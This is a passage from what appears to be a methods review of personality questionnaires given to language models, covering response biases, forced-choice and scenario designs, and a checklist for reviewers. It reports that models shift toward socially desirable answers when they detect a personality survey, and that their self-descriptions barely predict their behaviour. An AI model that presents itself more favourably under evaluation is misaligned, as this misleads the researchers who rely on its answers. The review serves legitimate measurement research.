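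Even after correction, an uneven spread of answers may not reflect an opinion. In all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models that the paper *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* could compare, tuning made the choice of a random number less even, though that task involves no opinion. A tendency to agree also remains after averaging, and estimating it requires reverse-keyed items.

Most of these differences don't show up in the trait scores. A model that gives all five options equal probability has an expected score of 3 on every trait, and so do Ada and Finn once the researcher averages over the rotations. Corrected scores can therefore look like an ordinary profile even when they contain no information about the model.

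## Designing questions that resist the biases

Someone writing a new test can choose a format in which a bias cancels out, which is often simpler than correcting the scores afterwards. No available format removes every bias.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the items reverse-keyed | Any constant lean towards one end of the scale | A preference for the middle; flattering answers | Writing good opposing statements |
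| Scale reversed on half the items | A preference for a letter or line | Agreement bias; a preference for the middle; flattering answers | Almost nothing |
| Forced choice, in both orders | Scale-end preference; most label and position preference | Hidden near-ties; scores that are only relative | Two prompts per pair, and harder scoring |
| Scenarios with several possible actions | The rating scale | Label and position preference; flattering answers | Thousands of new items |
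| Items about the behaviour of language models | Questions that only make sense for people | Every response bias | Testing many models to find the traits |
| Ratings of words | A constant offset for each model | Differences in how widely models use the scale | Millions of ratings |

### Balanced keying and mixed scales

Reverse-keying half the items cancels both a constant lean towards agreement and a constant preference for the first option. The item writer has to come up with opposing statements that are equally easy to agree with.

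Meyer and colleagues' untested proposal to reverse the scale on half the items requires no extra prompts in a balanced test. For a trait with 60 items, the researcher could list agreement first for 15 forward-keyed and 15 reverse-keyed items, and last for the other 30, split the same way. This gives the four combinations of keying and answer order needed to estimate the trait, the scale-end preference and the first-position preference. It takes 60 prompts, whereas showing every item in both orders would take 120. Each estimate is about as precise as in an ordinary balanced test.

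The drawback is that every cell contains different statements. If one cell happens to get several statements that almost anyone would agree with, the result looks like a bias. Randomly reassigning the statements to cells for each run reduces this risk.

In *Stance Drift* (2026), reversing the scale on every item moved one of the summary measures only from 0.570 to 0.584. But agreement was still at the same end of the scale for all items within each run, so this did not test the mixed design.

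### Forced choice brings the letters back

In a forced-choice test, the respondent picks between statements instead of rating each one:

```
Which statement describes you better?

(A) You make friends easily.
(B) You finish what you start.

Answer:
```

Suppose that the appeal of each statement is the respondent's level on that trait plus a general tendency to agree, *b*. The choice depends on the difference,

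(extraversion + *b*) − (conscientiousness + *b*) = extraversion − conscientiousness,

so *b* drops out. Yara, who agrees with everything, can't agree with both statements here. However, the model has to answer with a letter again, and Ada and Finn both pick (A). The researcher therefore has to ask about each pair in both orders. This table shows how often four invented respondents choose "You make friends easily".

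| Respondent | Listed first | Listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prefers that statement | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Finn, who always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leans towards that statement and the first line | 90% | 30% | 60% |

Finn and the random respondent have the same average, so researchers should publish the results for each order too.

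Averaging also understates the preference in the last row. *DIAL* (2026), a study of language models that judge other models' answers, gives the order effect its own term instead:

log odds of choosing *i* over *j* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ + *b* if *i* comes first, and *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *b* if it comes second.

*s* is the appeal of an option, and *b* is now the bias toward the option on the first line. Percentages of 90 and 30 correspond to log odds of 2.20 and −0.85. Half their sum is 0.675, which converts back to a 66% preference for the statement, and half their difference gives *b* = 1.52. This calculation doesn't help with Finn, whose answers are the same for every pair.

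*DIAL* also gives the conditions under which a researcher can show each pair in only one order. Suppose X comes before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. A model that always picks the first option would then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No ranking can produce this cycle, so the order effect is visible. But if the extraversion statements always came first and the conscientiousness statements second, a preference for the first option would look like extraversion.

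Order effects in pairs can be modest. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which uses replications of political science studies, reports that swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Repeating identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4%, so order caused most of the changes. The direction of the effect differed between the studies.

### Does a tie mean that the model is indifferent?

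The best-known use of two-order forced choice is *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of values in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. The outcomes came from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot. The researchers told the models to reply with only "A" or "B". For most experiments, they sampled ten answers in each order at temperature 1, which means the model draws each answer at random according to its probability. They then pooled the answers from both orders.

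They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ:

probability of preferring *x* to *y* = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. If the pooled answers are split 50–50, the best fit gives *x* and *y* the same average utility. An answer that depends entirely on position therefore enters the model as a tie.

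Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is correct, because models use "always pick A" or "always pick B" to express indifference. Among the pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o often favoured A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. In their example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They also found that pooling both orders made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

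The better fit is weak evidence for indifference. The Thurstonian model has no term for order, so cancelling an order effect should improve its predictions whatever caused the effect. The car example is more convincing because GPT-4o responds to the content when the options differ enough. But it shows only that GPT-4o values $3,000 and a car similarly, and the order effect could still hide a slight preference.

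In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) looked for such hidden preferences by asking GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between wall colours for a child's room. The colours were in four groups, from ideal to harsh. At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98% of the time within each group, so all twelve combinations of model and group looked indifferent after averaging. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference for a colour.

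Their invented example shows how this happens. Colour *a* has a utility of 5, colour *b* has 5.1, and being listed first adds 0.2. Without randomness, whichever colour comes first wins. With random noise between −0.4 and +0.4 added to the first colour's utility, *b* wins 37.5% of the time when listed second and 87.5% when listed first. Averaged over both orders, *b* wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for *b*.

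A tie at temperature zero is therefore poor evidence of indifference. Mazeika and colleagues avoided that problem by sampling at temperature 1, but 20 answers per pair still leave a standard error of up to 11 percentage points. Separating a 55% preference from an even split would take about 400 answers. Fitting one utility model to many pairs partly compensates for the small samples, but only if a single ranking describes the language model's choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which controls for order, wording and labels, argues that several rankings describe them better.

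Another check is to change the labels. Mazeika and colleagues replaced A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y, and the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated. This is evidence that the broad ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the labels. But when the outcomes are very different, the correlation can stay high even if many near-ties change order.

Yin and colleagues also found that the models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. If the same happens with self-descriptions, answers would lean towards the first option in pairs of flattering statements and the second in pairs of unflattering ones, so a single correction for the whole test would fail. Asking every pair in both orders avoids this problem because it does not assume that the bias is the same for every pair.

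### Matching statements for desirability

A model answering a forced-choice question can still choose the more flattering statement. A pair like "You help others" and "You lose your temper" mainly measures whether the respondent knows which one sounds better. Test writers therefore pair statements with similar social desirability.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, arranged 120 personality items into blocks of three. Each block contained statements about three different traits, with desirability ratings within two points of each other on a ten-point scale. The models ranked the three statements from most to least like themselves. The researchers showed each block in all six orders and used five different sets of blocks, for a total of 1,200 prompts.

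They compared the results with those from a seven-point Likert test, using a consistency index for each format. The last column shows the average size of the scale-end preference *b*, calculated from the Likert index, which can be at most 3 on this scale.

| Model | Forced-choice index | Likert index | Implied size of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.824 | 0.333 | 2.33 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.784 | 0.853 | 0.51 |
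| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.858 | 0.777 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.923 | 0.733 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.901 | 0.668 | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.928 | 0.701 | 1.05 |

Li and colleagues conclude that forced choice is more reliable than Likert ratings, but the two indices they compare measure different things. The Likert index is 1 minus one-seventh of the gap between forward-keyed and reverse-scored items. That gap is twice the size of *b* if both kinds of item are equally easy to agree with. The forced-choice index is the share of the six orders in which the more common ranking of two statements appears. It cannot fall below 0.5, the score of a model that always ranks the first line highest, and random rankings would average about 0.66. A forced-choice index of 0.784 is therefore much weaker evidence of reliability than it seems next to a Likert index of 0.777.

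The forced-choice figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 are still good, because two statements kept the same ranking in about 5.5 of the six orders. Li and colleagues also describe forced-choice scores as less sensitive to temperature, but they tested temperature only with the forced-choice format.

Forced-choice scores are also harder to interpret. Li and colleagues gave a forward-keyed statement 1 point for first place, 0 for second and −1 for third. If all three statements in a block are forward-keyed, the points add up to zero, so a respondent can gain on one trait only by losing on another. Psychologists call such scores ipsative. The models scored much lower on extraversion this way than on the Likert scale, and Li and colleagues take the lower scores to be closer to the models' real character. The lower scores could also mean that the models ranked statements about duty above statements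 about parties, even if they would agree with both.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) addressed both problems in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They wrote 30 pairs of statements, matched much more closely for desirability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the statements on a nine-point scale, and the largest gap within a pair was 0.18. The respondent answers from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is).

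To get scores that are not merely relative, they used item response theory, which estimates the trait levels that best explain all the answers together. Pairs that mix forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements make this possible. Suppose a respondent is 2 points above average on extraversion and 1 point above on conscientiousness. A pair of forward-keyed statements gives a difference of 2 − 1 = 1, but so would levels of 0 and −1. Pairing the extraversion statement with a reverse-keyed conscientiousness statement gives 2 − (−1) = 3. Adding the two results gives 4, which is twice the extraversion level.

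Such pairs are hard to write when the statements must be closely matched in desirability. Li and colleagues found that forward-keyed statements are more desirable for every trait except neuroticism, so a statement like "You work hard" rarely has a reverse-keyed partner that sounds equally good. Statements about staying calm help because they are both flattering and reverse-keyed for neuroticism. Okada and colleagues used a selection procedure that balanced the keys as well as desirability.

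They then gave nine models 50 invented personas with known trait levels. Each model answered once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to make the best possible impression. The measure of flattering answers was

effect = mean change in the trait score / standard deviation of the changes,

with the sign adjusted so that a positive value means a more desirable profile. The effect was consistently large with Likert ratings of the same 60 statements. It was substantially smaller with the matched pairs, and the scores still largely recovered the personas' assigned traits.

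This is good evidence that matching limits deliberate faking. It is less direct evidence about ordinary answers, since a model might lean towards flattering statements without being told to. Dividing by the standard deviation can also make a small change look large if the change is nearly the same for every persona. A left-to-right scale still allows a preference for the left side or the middle number, so the pairs need to be shown with the sides swapped.

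Question format may matter less when the prompt gives the model a personality than when the model describes itself. *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 with 50 characters and 500 scenarios, comparing a choice among three ways of handling feelings at work with separate ratings of each. Every significant correlation between personality and strategy had the same direction in both formats.

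### Situations instead of statements

A scenario item avoids the rating scale by asking what to do in a particular situation. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built a test of this kind called TRAIT. They started with 71 items from two human questionnaires, one for the Big Five and one for the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour, then combined each with five everyday situations from a large database of common-sense knowledge to produce 8,000 scenarios.

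In one extraversion item, the user takes walks to clear their mind, but inviting friends has made the walks social instead of peaceful. Two of the four options express high extraversion, such as continuing the social walks, and two express low extraversion, such as walking alone. Two psychologists judged which level each option expressed in 200 sampled items, and they were right 97.5% of the time.

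Lee and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. For TRAIT, they swapped the positions of the high and low options, and for the Likert questionnaires they reversed the scale. The table shows the percentages of answers that changed and of questions the models refused to answer when they could reply freely.

| Test | Changed with option order | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| TRAIT, Big Five | 33.5% | 3.1% |
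| Big Five Inventory | 62.0% | 53.9% |
| IPIP-NEO, 300 items | 62.3% | 49.5% |
| Anthropic's model-written test, Big Five | 36.7% | 41.7% |
| TRAIT, Dark Triad | 28.2% | 3.3% |
| Short Dark Triad | 66.5% | 45.7% |

Refusals fall sharply, which is easy to explain because giving advice about a walk does not require a model to claim a personality. The improvement in order sensitivity is harder to interpret. If an answer to TRAIT counts as changed only when it moves between high and low, random answers would change 50% of the time, compared with 80% on a five-point scale. Anthropic's test uses ordinary self-descriptions with yes-or-no answers, and its 36.7% is close to TRAIT's 33.5%, so having fewer possible answers may account for much of the improvement. A third of the answers still change, which is a lot, so a scenario test also needs both orders. *GYROval* warns about fixed target positions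 in general. In a scenario test, if the high option always has the same letter, each model's preference for that letter becomes a constant part of its score.

The answers also varied between situations. The five scenarios built from one description split three to two between high and low answers 51.9% of the time for agreeableness and 53.1% for extraversion. Five coin tosses would split that way 62.5% of the time, so the models were not much more consistent than chance, although Lee and colleagues compare the variation to how people behave differently in different situations. The models were far more consistent on narcissism, where all five answers agreed 61.2% of the time, but a model trained to avoid unpleasant advice would produce the same result.

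### Items written for language models

Poor results on human questionnaires might only mean that human traits are the wrong ones to ask models about. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Each of 12 kinds of behaviour had 20 statements with a five-point scale, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios with four options. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

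Contreras grouped the items using factor analysis, which finds items whose scores rise and fall together across respondents, rather than choosing the groups in advance. He kept 100 of the 240 statements, and these formed five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The traits reappeared when he analysed the two halves of the data separately, and Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each.

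To compare these self-descriptions with behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary requests. A group of 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies for the five traits, and three language models rated all of them. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-description and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
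| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The human and model raters broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' descriptions of themselves hardly predicted either set of ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. Self-rated verbosity, the best case, correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

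With only 25 models, the individual correlations are imprecise, and the interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Unreliable ratings could also have lowered the correlations, but Contreras estimates that the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The 95% interval for the mean correlation is −0.07 to 0.18, which rules out a moderate average relationship on these 20 requests. Other requests might bring out more of the behaviour the items describe.

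Response bias could be part of the explanation, despite the reverse-keyed items. Contreras set the direction of each item from the factor analysis, not from the meaning its writer intended. If a general tendency to agree created one of the factors, opposing statements would both count in the same direction, and the bias would remain in the score. Checking whether opposing statements about the same behaviour received opposite signs would show whether this happened.

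The statements and the scenarios covered the same 12 kinds of behaviour but produced unrelated rankings of the models (average correlation −0.067). Replacing Likert items with scenarios can therefore change a model's profile, and neither ranking is clearly the right one.

### Rating words instead of oneself

Another approach avoids self-description altogether. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open-weight models rate 107,083 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, funny or masculine a word is. Each model rated each word five times at temperature 1, which produced 74.9 million ratings. They described a rating as

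rating = overall mean + consensus about the word + model offset + model-by-word difference + noise.

The consensus is the part of the ratings that the models share. For example, all of them might give "funeral" a low rating for humour. (Kriegmair and Wulff call this part "trait", which is nearly the opposite of a personality trait.) The offset is a model's tendency to give high or low ratings to everything. The model-by-word difference is how far a model's ratings of a particular word consistently differ from what the consensus and its offset predict. Each model rated each word several times, so the analysis can separate this difference from noise.

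Consensus accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the model-by-word difference for 16.9% on average. Offsets and noise made up the rest. The model-by-word share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. When the researchers simulated data without such differences, the same analysis gave a share of less than 0.033%, so chance cannot explain the result.

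They also checked whether they could predict a model's differences on one scale from its differences on the other 13. Predictions from the model's own ratings explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as predictions from other models' ratings. Neither a preference for high numbers nor random noise would produce this pattern, so it is better evidence of lasting differences between models than most questionnaire results.

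But the analysis removes only a constant offset. Here are invented ratings of how funny three words are.

| Word | Model P | Model Q | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Penguin | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Pickle | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Mean | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

Model Q rates every word one point higher than model P, so the offset captures the whole difference. Model R differs from P in substance, because it rates desks funnier than penguins. Model S ranks the words as P does but avoids the ends of the scale. The analysis counts both R's and S's differences from P as model-by-word differences, although S differs only in how it uses the scale. Some of the 16.9% could therefore be response style. An analysis that also let each model stretch or shrink the scale would show how much.

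Even real differences in ratings may not be differences in personality. Some of the scales measure something closer to knowledge, such as the age at which people learn a word, so a model can differ from the others by being wrong. Rating "penguin" as funnier than other models do is also very different from being sociable or cautious. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in context, and whether they predict anything about a model's behavior.

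## Judging a claim that a model has a stable profile

A paper or a developer's report might describe a model as agreeable, conscientious and low in neuroticism. This could mean that the model would get the same scores on another run, that the scores distinguish it from other models, or that they predict how it treats its users. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, so a reviewer first has to find out which one is meant.

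### What to ask

A reviewer can usually settle the first six of these questions from the paper's data and the scoring key. The seventh takes another experiment.

1. How often did the model give each answer? Trait means can hide a model that repeats "moderately accurate", but a count of its answers can't. The paper should also name any models the researchers dropped. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, report that they excluded two Llama 3.1 models because both kept answering "somewhat like me" whatever the item.
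2. What share of each trait's items is reverse-keyed? Separate means for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items let anyone calculate the scale-end preference.
3. In which orders did the options appear? The scale should run in both directions, with results for each. Shuffling the questions is a different check and can't replace this one.
4. Which output counted as the answer, and did the researchers check that same output for bias?
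5. What happened to invalid answers? Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, discard a whole run if it contains one invalid answer. On a 44-item test, a 1% chance of an invalid answer per item would cost them 36% of their runs, and the remaining runs might not be typical. They publish the number of invalid answers, so a reader can judge.
6. What would a model that ignored the statements have scored? The paper should give the trait scores for each constant answer, and the reliability figures too.
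7. Do the scores predict behaviour in a task that shares neither the rating scale nor the persona prompt with the questionnaire?

### The strongest favourable case

The best evidence that personality tests can work on language models comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. Serapio-García and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They tested 18 models, from base models such as Llama 2 to GPT-4o. They gave each model the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI), and 11 scales for related traits such as aggression and creativity.

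Reliability statistics need many respondents whose answers vary. The researchers created 1,250 respondents for each model by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of describing the scale. One biography is about gardening, photography and baking pies, and another is about someone with depression and anxiety who rarely goes out. Each model answered every item in a separate prompt.

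The table gives results for six of the models. The last two columns show average correlations between scores on the two inventories, first for the same trait and then for different traits.

| Model | Cronbach's alpha, IPIP-NEO | Same trait | Different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B (base) | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 70B (base) | −0.63 to 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
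| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

The base models failed, and the large instruction-tuned models did very well. Serapio-García and colleagues also required the same-trait correlation to exceed the different-trait correlations by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B met this standard, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

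PaLM 62B works as an accidental constant-answer baseline. Its alphas are poor, but McDonald's omega, which measures how well a single factor explains the answers to a set of items, is 1.00 for all five traits. This would happen if PaLM gave nearly the same answer to every item within a prompt and that answer changed from prompt to prompt. Reverse scoring then turns the shared answer into opposite scores, which lowers alpha, while some statistical software flips such items back before it calculates omega. For *n* items, with *d* the difference between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed shares, such a respondent has

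α = (*n*/(*n* − 1)) × (1 − 1/(*nd*²)).

A 60-item trait with 36 items keyed one way and 24 the other gives α = 0.59, and a 33–27 split gives α = −0.68. PaLM's alphas were 0.57 for extraversion and −0.55 for conscientiousness. These splits are guesses chosen to fit PaLM's alphas, so the explanation would have to be checked against the real key. But the example shows why a reviewer should not accept omega alone. The paper required all three of its reliability measures to reach 0.70, so it rejected PaLM.

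By the same formula, a lean shared by all items can't produce an alpha of 0.95 on a fairly balanced scale, so the good results are hard to dismiss as bias. To reach that value, GPT-4o's answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items must have moved in opposite directions as the prompts changed.

The paper handles option order less well, because every scale in its list of prompts runs from disagreement at 1 to agreement at the highest number. A preference for the last option therefore looks like a preference for agreement. This matters little for the correlations, because a preference that stays the same in all 1,250 prompts can't create differences between them. But it could still shift a model's average score, so the lack of reversed scales is a bigger problem for a claim about the model's default profile.

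For models other than PaLM, the researchers used software that let the model output only a valid option, so it could not refuse to answer. The researchers acknowledge that freely generated text might give a more realistic picture.

The main limit is that the 1,250 respondents are 50 biographies, each repeated in 25 wordings, so the correlations show how consistently a model plays a described person. If GPT-4o sounds shy on one item when it plays the person who rarely goes out, it tends to sound shy on the others. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found the same ability with their simulated employees, and it does not imply that GPT-4o has a level of extraversion without a biography. The repetition also makes the sample look larger than it is. With 50 independent respondents, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% interval of about 0.83 to 0.94, which is still strong.

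Choi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues as a second claim that models respond consistently, in this case across many variants of the prompt. Such consistency is evidence that the scores don't just result from a particular wording. But a fixed tendency to agree would also produce consistent answers across rewordings, so the questions about keying and order still apply.

### Steering is a different claim

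Serapio-García and colleagues also tried to change the scores by adding adjectives to the biographies. They used 104 adjectives across the five traits, with nine levels for each trait. For extraversion, the levels ran from "extremely introverted" through "a bit introverted" to "extremely extraverted", and Flan-PaLM 540B's median score went from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the average rank correlation between requested and measured levels was at least 0.80. Setting all five traits at once was harder, but GPT-4o's and Flan-PaLM 540B's scores on each trait still shifted by at least 2.5 points on average.

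Response bias can't explain this, because a model that always leans the same way can't follow nine levels, or lower its answers on the reverse-keyed items while raising them on the others. The experiment is good evidence that users and developers can steer a capable model's self-description, even if the same model's unprompted scores are entirely an artefact.

The researchers also checked whether the steering affected the models' writing. Four models wrote social media posts under the same 2,250 persona prompts, and a program called Apply Magic Sauce estimated personality from the posts. Questionnaire scores and text-based scores had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier work on people. They conclude that the questionnaire captures latent personality that shows in the model's behaviour.

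However, the same adjectives were in the prompt for both tasks. If the prompt were the only link between questionnaire and posts, their expected correlation would be

*r*(questionnaire, posts) = *r*(prompt, questionnaire) × *r*(prompt, posts).

For extraversion in Flan-PaLM 540B, this is 0.97 × 0.76 = 0.74. The five traits average 0.65, close to the published 0.67. The comparison is rough, because the published figure averages four models and includes prompts aimed at other traits. But it suggests that the prompt could account for nearly all of the agreement between questionnaire scores and posts. A better test would compare the two among prompts that request the same trait level, or with no persona. The human figure is also a poor benchmark, because those people weren't told to show a particular level of a trait.

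Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, offer more evidence for steering. They gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person to match each one. When the models answered as those people, they largely reproduced the original traits. The prompts also introduced stereotypes. When the researchers set the answers to the maximum for psychoticism, a scale for cold and impulsive behaviour, the share of GPT-4o's invented people who were non-binary rose from 29% to 89%. A persona prompt can evidently change much more than the trait it names.

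The abstract of the *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper limits its claim about measurement to some models "under specific prompting configurations". Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* omits this limit and says that chatbots' personality "can be reliably tested and precisely shaped". In St John's College, Cambridge's *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, Serapio-García talks about how models "mimic personality", which fits the evidence better.

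### Looking for the human factors

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested whether language models answer personality tests the way people do. They first gave a 50-item Big Five test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, without personas, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people. Their measure of agreement bias is twice the scale-end preference *b*. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5, so their answers were shifted 0.75 of a point towards agreement on every item, far more than those of nearly all the people. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which is high but within the human range, since about one person in nine scored higher.

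The second experiment used the 60-item BFI-2 and 100 personas per model to test which items rise and fall together across respondents. When people take the test, the items sort into five groups that match the five traits, with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items on opposite sides of each group. None of the three models produced five clean groups. GPT-4 partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, while the other two models did not.

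Sühr and colleagues conclude that the test lacks measurement invariance. A test has this property when answers relate to the underlying trait in the same way in both populations. Without it, a 4 from a model doesn't mean the same thing as a 4 from a person, so comparing a model with human norms makes no sense. The result is a good reason to doubt human labels for these models' scores, but it isn't decisive. A hundred respondents is a small sample for 60 items. A neuroticism group also can't appear unless the personas differ in neuroticism, and a line such as "I love to hike" gives little information about that trait.

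Serapio-García and colleagues got a somewhat better result in an exploratory factor analysis of the IPIP-NEO. Over 72% of the items grouped with the expected trait for Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, but under 45% did for Llama 2-Chat 7B and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. Even for GPT-4o, the scores from this analysis matched the ordinary trait scores well for openness (a correlation of 0.90) but poorly for extraversion (0.41). The researchers consider factor analysis unsuitable for their data because the same few biographies recur in it.

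Both studies had to use personas to get enough variation in the answers. Sühr and colleagues found that the answers hardly varied without them, even at higher temperatures. A clean five-factor result would therefore mainly show that the model has learned how traits correlate in people.

### When the questions come in another order

Tosato and colleagues measured how stable each of 29 models was, most of them with open weights, on the BFI and a questionnaire about darker traits such as narcissism. They asked the questions one at a time in a conversation and kept the earlier answers in the context. In the main experiment, they repeated this with 250 random question orders at temperature zero, so almost nothing except the order could change the answers.

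Larger models were more stable, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on individual questions. The effect on a trait score depends on whether the answers vary independently. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3. If nine items of a trait vary like this independently, the standard deviation of the trait score is only 0.1, but if an early answer shifts all the later ones in the same direction, it can stay at 0.3. A reviewer should ask for the spread of the trait scores as well as of the single answers. Tosato and colleagues report that reordering alone can shift the measured personality considerably.

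Reasoning before answering made the answers less stable in most cases, although it had reduced position bias on exam questions. A self-description has no correct answer, so the model can build a different justification each time and reach a different answer. The reasoning experiments ran at temperature 0.6, which allows the reasoning to vary between runs. The models also generally gave their chosen answers a higher probability when they reasoned, so even answers given with high confidence could be unstable. Rewriting the items to suit language models made no clear difference to stability.

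The paper suggests that current models lack "the architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. This claim goes beyond the data, because the experiments varied prompts and models without isolating any feature of the architecture. The results are compatible with the high reliability that Serapio-García and colleagues found, since that study gave its models one item at a time, with no earlier answers to build on. Stability over weeks or months is a separate question, and the 2024 study *Personality testing of large language models* found it to be limited.

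### Likeable answers count as the trait

A respondent who wants to make a good impression agrees that they make friends easily and disagrees that they prefer to be alone. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. The answers depend on what each statement means, so the bias looks exactly like a trait.

Suppose a model's true extraversion is 3.0 and it presents itself as 0.7 points more outgoing. Its mean answer is then 3.7 on the forward-keyed items and 2.3 on the reverse-keyed ones. The formulas that separate a trait from a scale-end preference give

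*θ* = 3 + (3.7 − 2.3)/2 = 3.7 and *b* = (3.7 + 2.3)/2 − 3 = 0.

When a model favours flattering answers, the whole distortion ends up in the trait estimate, and the model appears to have no bias. Reversing the scale or relabelling the options doesn't help, because the model keeps choosing the flattering text wherever it appears.

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues revealed social desirability bias by giving models a 100-item Big Five test in batches of different sizes, with a new chat for each batch. A model is more likely to detect a personality test when it sees 20 of the questions together. GPT-4's scores follow.

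| Trait | One question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

Scores on every trait moved in the direction people tend to admire. The other models, including Claude 3, Llama 3 and PaLM 2, shifted the same way, and larger and newer models generally shifted more. After seeing only five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey changed its answers to a single question about as much as showing it five questions did.

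Acquiescence is a poor explanation for this shift. When Salecha and colleagues added negations to make every item reverse-keyed, the average shift fell from about 0.8 points to 0.4 but kept its direction. If growing agreement had caused the other 0.4 points, a version with only forward-keyed items should have shifted more than the ordinary mixture. It shifted 0.76 points, slightly less than the mixture, so the reverse-keyed version may have moved less because of difficulty with the negations.

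It's unclear which of GPT-4's two profiles better matches its behaviour. Developers train assistants to be helpful and even-tempered, so the more flattering scores could be more accurate. But a neuroticism score that drops by more than one human standard deviation when the prompt gets longer is not a stable property of the model. A reviewer can ask the researchers to repeat the test with one item per prompt and with many, or to use pairs of statements matched for desirability, as Okada and colleagues did.

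Social desirability can also produce results that look like a stable profile. A model that scored all five traits only by how pleasant a biography sounds would have high alphas, and its scores on two inventories would agree. Only the correlations between different traits would reveal the problem, because they would be as strong as those for the same trait. GPT-3.5 Turbo partly fits this pattern, with correlations of 0.55 for different traits and 0.84 for the same trait. GPT-4o separates the traits better, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.90.

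### Scores against behaviour

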